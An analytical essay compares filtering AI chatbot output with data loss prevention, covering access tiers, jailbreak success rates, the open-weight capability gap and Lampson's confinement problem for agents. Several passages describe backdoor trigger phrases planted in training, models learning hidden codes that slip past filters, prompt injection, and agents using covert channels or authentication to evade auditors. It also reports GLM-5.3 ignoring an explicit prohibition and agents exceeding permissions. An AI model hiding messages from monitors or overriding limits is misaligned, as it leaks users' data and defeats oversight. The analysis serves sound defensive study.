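Access tiers let private companies decide who may use the best tools for certain kinds of security work. OpenAI could use its criterion of strengthening the wider cybersecurity ecosystem to admit or exclude almost anyone. A provider may reasonably hold back details that would help a fraudster prepare a better application. It could still tell honest applicants whether they were rejected because of a document, an account or their line of work, and let them appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision.

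Outside pressure has changed one such rule. Project Glasswing's members had signed confidentiality agreements that limited what they could tell others about the threats they found. Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, asked Anthropic to reconsider, and in May 2026 the company said members could share information about those threats outside the programme, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Anthropic said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality. A power company in a country with no influence in Washington would have found it harder to get the rule changed.

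The monitoring that makes tiers safer also collects sensitive material. A tester's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's systems, and anyone who stole the provider's logs could use those flaws to break in. Anthropic kept all traffic for 30 days when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring and possible government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". Individual applicants must also submit identity documents.

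Anthropic planned to introduce a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. The customer stores the data in cloud infrastructure it controls, and by default its own staff do any human review. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse. In the meantime, some organisations are exempt from data retention. OpenAI lets customers keep their Daybreak use out of its training data, but approval doesn't include zero data retention.

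Leaving the review to the customer works well if the danger is one dishonest employee, because colleagues can investigate her and the client's secrets stay inside the firm. If criminals have set up the whole firm to get access, they would be reviewing themselves, and the provider would have to rely on its automated checks.

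## Where does the comparison with data loss prevention break?

A chatbot's provider owns the program that writes the messages and can retrain it to change what it writes. This is the provider's biggest advantage over a firm that relies on DLP. When an insurance firm's employee copies a list of 4,000 customers from Excel into an email, the firm can't retrain Excel, so its best chance is to catch the email on its way out. Most of the other differences work against the provider.

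### The provider runs the sender

Training prevents some harmful answers before a filter checks them, though how many depends on the model and the attack. In Anthropic's 2025 test, 86% of machine-written jailbreaks worked on Claude when no classifier was running. In OpenAI's hacking-related jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests. A DLP tool lacks this earlier safeguard, because Excel and Outlook don't refuse to process a customer list.

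The provider can also read the prompt. If the insurance employee and her friend agree in a café that an email before noon means the Harlow takeover is going ahead, the firm's mail server has no record of the agreement. A chatbot's user normally has to explain a secret code to the model in the conversation itself, which is why it helped Anthropic to check the question and the answer together.

However, a chatbot takes instructions from the user who receives its output. The rival firm can't type commands into the insurer's copy of Excel, but anyone with an account can type them into a chatbot, and a model doesn't reliably rank its provider's instructions above the user's. In tests by Deep and colleagues, security rules in the system prompt failed by round 49. Training makes a model less likely to comply with commands that break the provider's rules, so filtering is still easier than in data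 loss prevention. But training doesn't enforce a rule the way a blocked USB port does.

A company that rents a model, such as an insurance firm building a customer chatbot, can read the prompts but has little say over what the model was trained to refuse.

### A sender that encodes only when asked

The owner of Lampson's tax program wrote it to get the customer's accounts. An ordinary chat model has no owner trying to receive secret signals from it, and when it writes in Base64, it does so because the user asked. The provider can therefore mostly ignore signals sent through timing and system load, which makes its job much easier than Lampson's.

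A saboteur with access to a model's training data or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could teach the model that a harmless phrase means "answer in code". When a user includes the phrase in a question about the weather, the model replies with a forecast whose wording carries the message. The question and the forecast both look ordinary, so a classifier could miss the message even if it reads the whole exchange.

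Testing is unlikely to uncover the phrase. If the saboteur picked it from 2⁶⁴ equally likely possibilities, someone who tested a million a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. Looking inside the model may not help either. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that researchers can find a hidden channel in a model's internals only if they can interpret the features they see there, and that deliberate obfuscation prevents this.

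Models can also develop a hidden code without a saboteur. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models trained together, under pressure from an adversary, developed simple ways of hiding messages. Such a code is hard to predict because many would work equally well. If two models have to agree on whether "big" or "large" stands for 1, either will do, and chance during training determines which they use. An observer who can't rerun the training can't work out which it was. A provider therefore can't assume it is safe to punish a model in training for everything its output filter catches. The model may learn to stop writing harmful answers, or to write them in a form the filter misses.

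A provider can destroy many of a tampered model's hidden messages by rewriting its answers. Schroeder de Witt concedes that no known scheme for hiding messages has a general guarantee against a monitor that alters the text, though the sender can repeat a damaged message. A saboteur also has to reach the training data or the weights, which the provider can guard with ordinary access controls. But once somebody has tampered with a model, the provider loses the advantage it had over Lampson and has to treat the sender as hostile.

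### Nobody can list the harmful answers

A firm decides that its customers' policy numbers are confidential and can list them all for exact matching, but no AI provider has a complete list of harmful answers to match against.

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. Software can always determine whether an email contains a particular policy number, but there are semantic questions that no general method can answer, as the following argument about computer programs shows.

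Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever delete the user's files. If we add a line that deletes everything to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program deletes files exactly when the old one finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial question about which inputs a program accepts.

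Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to chatbots, which write a lot of code. Under the theorem, no filter can correctly sort every possible program into malware and harmless software. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. The practical difficulty remains, but antivirus companies have faced it for decades and still sell useful products, so they seem the right comparison for an output filter.

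Even a filter that could analyze a program perfectly could not determine what the reader meant to do with it. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, says that when closed models refused to help Hugging Face during the 2026 attack on it, the company turned to GLM, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the version as GLM-5.2. A better classifier might still have blocked the defenders, because their questions resemble an attacker's.

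Purpose matters in DLP as well. A claims handler may send a medical report to a hospital but not to her private mailbox, and her firm can check who she is and where the report is going. An AI provider sees only the question, which makes filtering harder. The best reply to this objection is that the provider can limit the filter to a few subjects, such as nerve agents, where almost nobody needs the detailed answer, and ask other users for evidence of their purpose through access tiers. DLP vendors accepted some mistakes when they began training classifiers to handle unlisted documents. The provider has to accept more because it is judging a reader it doesn't know.

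### What a stranger has to lose

The insurance firm knows its employee's name, address and salary, and she knows it can fire or sue her. If the firm catches only one thief in ten, and a caught thief loses $30,000 in wages before finding another job, an employee who steals loses $3,000 on average, not counting any lawsuit or criminal charge. A stranger who misuses a chatbot may risk only a $20 subscription. Even if the provider catches nine in ten such users, he loses $18 on average and can open another account the next day.

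This gap explains why a leaky DLP system can still be worth having, while a leaky output filter may not deter anybody. A firm can act on its DLP logs after a leak. A provider's logs may lead to a false name and a prepaid card, so the filter has to stop the answer when it is written.

Chatbot users also share what they learn. An employee who finds a hole in her firm's DLP rules can use it only against that firm, and probably keeps quiet about it. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats a chatbot can post it online, and anyone who reads the post can use it until the provider fixes the flaw.

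There are two good replies. The first is that a known suspect is not always the culprit. Malware on an employee's laptop sends data under her name, and the firm gains nothing by dismissing her. The second is that the firm has to give the employee the customer list every day so she can do her job, and its inspector must then separate her legitimate uses from theft. The provider owes a stranger no particular answer, so it can refuse a question about nerve agents without stopping anyone's work except a few specialists'. This helps on rare and dangerous subjects, but much less on programming, where the provider would lose most of its customers if it refused everybody.

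Identity checks narrow the gap further, but only for users who go through them. Anonymity makes filtering public traffic harder than DLP, and a better classifier won't change what a banned user stands to lose.

### When another model will answer

Only the insurer has its customer list, so if a DLP tool keeps the list inside the company, a thief can't get it from a competitor. But when a chatbot refuses a request, the user may just turn to another chatbot or to an open-weight model on his own computer.

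People who run an open-weight model themselves can avoid its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, which the developer permanently gives up on release. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but users can often reverse it. NIST (2026) similarly warns in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that a good result against jailbreak prompts is no evidence that the safeguards would hold up against someone who hosts the model.

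How much a provider's filter achieves therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. The test favours open models, because it counts one as caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the benchmark data. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

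Three later measurements used different tests. AISI tested hacking skills on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch's index of hacking ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looked back to find the first public closed model that had matched each open one.

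| Measured | Source | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days |

The last figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scored the same as Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The table can't be read as a trend because its rows use different tests and different definitions of catching up.

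The true gap may be larger than most of these figures. Epoch's reasons are that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the original. Doubling Raschka's 93 days would still give a gap of only about six months.

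Hacking is the clearest example. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could build complete exploits by itself. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found similarly strong abilities in Zhipu's newest open-weight model. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

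These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that safeguards matter. But outside testers report something similar. The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of them, though it completed only three, at least once each. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 also turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

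So an output filter on a leading model mostly withholds what that model has gained over the best open-weight one, which is three to seven months of progress on these measurements. An attacker who doesn't need that extra capability can use an open-weight model instead. This reduces the harm done by each answer the filter misses and, by the same amount, the harm prevented by each one it catches.

The best reply is that a delay can be valuable. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, although finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it. People disagree about whether that is enough. The Next Web quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems which stop one attack can fend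 off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

The contrast with DLP is also less sharp than "unique" and "replaceable" suggest. Once the insurer's customer list is for sale on a criminal forum, the firm gains little by blocking another email that contains it. And no open-weight model can supply a password from a company's system prompt or a memo on the Harlow takeover, so substitutes don't matter for an output filter that guards such secrets.

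### Errors in a file and errors in an answer

A stolen 256-bit encryption key won't work if one bit is wrong, and a damaged archive may not open. Other files are still useful with some errors. If a thief garbles 40 rows of the 4,000-customer spreadsheet, he still has the other 3,960. More importantly, he can usually get an exact copy, because a correct original exists. He can attach a checksum, detect any damage and send the file again.

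A language model's encoded answer often has no correct original to check it against, and its errors compound. If a procedure has ten steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. If encoding the answer lowers its accuracy to 80% per step, it gets all ten right only about 11% of the time. This helps filtering somewhat, since an attacker who gets past the filter may still end up with a procedure that fails.

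Errors in a model's answer protect better when the reader can't detect them. Somebody who asks for attack code finds out within seconds if it doesn't run, and can ask for a correction. Models can also correct code themselves. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote scripts for its attacks and repaired them when they failed. Somebody who asks how to make a poison may discover a wrong temperature only after weeks of work, or by injuring himself. An experienced chemist might spot the mistake, so errors protect best against beginners. @IT's report mentions a related argument, that people who want to build biological or nuclear weapons face far higher practical barriers than people who want to attack software.

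The reader can also repeat the question and take the most common answer. If a yes-or-no answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time. Real errors are less independent, because a model that has misunderstood something will often misunderstand it again. Each attempt also gives the filter another chance to catch the code, and a filter that flags a quarter of coded answers has a 76% chance of flagging at least one in five attempts.

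A provider should count this difference as a small advantage in chemistry and biology and as almost none in hacking. The advantage may not last, because in tests by Zhu and colleagues, the most capable Claude model lost much less of its ability under jailbreaks than the smallest one did.

### An agent is much closer to Lampson's program

In the cases so far, the person who gives the instructions also receives the answer. That changes when a company gives an agent its own data. When the insurance firm asks an agent to settle claims, the agent reads medical reports and bank details, and the danger is that some of this reaches someone outside the firm. Lampson described the same arrangement in 1973, with a customer, a service that must see the customer's data, and an outsider who must not.

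Lampson worried about a program leaking data to its owner, but with an AI agent the relevant outsiders are different. If the insurer's agent runs on a model in somebody else's data centre, the model's owner receives the data anyway, because the model can't work without it, and the firm has to rely on a contract. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, nothing returns to the developer, which AISI lists among the benefits of open weights. In both cases the firm still has to worry about everybody else who can observe what the agent does.

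A firm also can't trust an agent merely because nobody built it to steal. Instructions hidden in an email can make the agent work for the sender, as in the data thefts from AI assistants described earlier. A model may also ignore its instructions without anyone prompting it to. In one of Irregular's tests, researchers expressly forbade GLM-5.3 to write out memorised code, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach the right answer. In several incidents in 2026, agents from leading laboratories went beyond what their developers had permitted.

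Two of Lampson's rules are awkward for agents. The first is that a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one job to the next. Otherwise it can collect data while working for one customer and pass it to its owner when the owner next runs it. Many agents keep notes between tasks because this makes them more useful, and an agent that handles a claim on Monday could repeat a detail of it in a letter to a different customer on Tuesday. The second rule is transitivity. If a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must be confined too. For an agent, this covers every search engine, translation service and second agent it uses. A travel agent program that can't contact an airline satisfies the rule, but it can't book flights.

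Lampson noted that if a service's owner pays for the computing it uses, the service can signal to the owner through the size of the bill, and that the customer can prevent this by paying for the computing directly. The same channel exists if a small vendor supplies the claims agent and pays a model company for every token. An agent that can use anywhere from one to a million tokens on a claim can pass the vendor up to about 20 bits per claim, enough for a four-digit PIN. If the insurance firm holds the account with the model company instead, the vendor never sees the token count.

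Schroeder de Witt argues that agents also weaken Lampson's fallback, which was to accept a leak and limit its capacity. In his slightly changed version of the tax program story, the customer can no longer calculate the bill herself and can check only that it looks plausible, so her only protection is a limit on how many bits can leak. There is no reason to expect an ordinary program to use those bits to leak the most damaging fact in her accounts, but an agent that can reason might. If the receiver can work out which fact a sensible agent would choose, the two don't need to agree on it beforehand, and one bit may be enough to leak it.

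Some of the insurer's secrets are of this kind. A random bit from the memo on the Harlow takeover is worthless, but a bit that tells someone the takeover is going ahead could make them rich. The same reasoning undermines Gligor's view that a channel leaking 18 satellite images an hour, out of 10,000, was a negligible threat. If the sender can tell which images matter, the spy may have what he wanted within the first hour.

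Schroeder de Witt then says that a limit on capacity limits the harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender isn't strategic, the two sides have no shared sense of which fact to send, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact. The last condition is easy to meet when the harm is spread over a lot of data. Leaking 4,000 payment card numbers takes about 200,000 bits, so a cap of a few bits a day protects them well. The condition is hard to meet for a single sensitive fact. If 1% of customers have a certain illness, whether a given customer has it amounts to only about 0.08 bits on average, so even a limit of 0.1 bits per customer is too high.

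One objection is that better models also make better inspectors. Schroeder de Witt replies that a more capable inspector gets better at reading messages and reducing the channel's capacity, which helps little once a single bit can do the damage, while a more capable agent gets better at choosing which bit to send. This reply is persuasive about inspectors that watch the channel, but less so when a firm limits what the agent may read, because an agent that has never seen a takeover memo has no information from it to send.

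His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He cites studies in which language models often settle on the same obvious choice when they have to coordinate without communicating, which supports the idea of a shared sense of what matters. But he calls the evidence that agents can build secure hidden channels in realistic settings "preliminary", and part of it comes from a forthcoming anonymous paper. Undetectable channels also require strong assumptions about what the sender and receiver share.

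Planted instructions make some of those assumptions unnecessary. An attacker who can get the agent to read his text can name the fact he wants and the signal he will watch for, so the agent doesn't have to guess what would be most useful to him. The firm may find those instructions if it searches the agent's mail. If two agents had worked out a code by themselves, there would be no such instructions to find.

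Auditors would have trouble with the second kind. They commonly test for a leak by posing as an accomplice and seeing whether anyone responds. Schroeder de Witt points out that this stops working once agents can authenticate each other, as some governance proposals would have them do. An auditor who gets no response then can't tell whether the agent has no hidden channel or has recognised him as an impostor.
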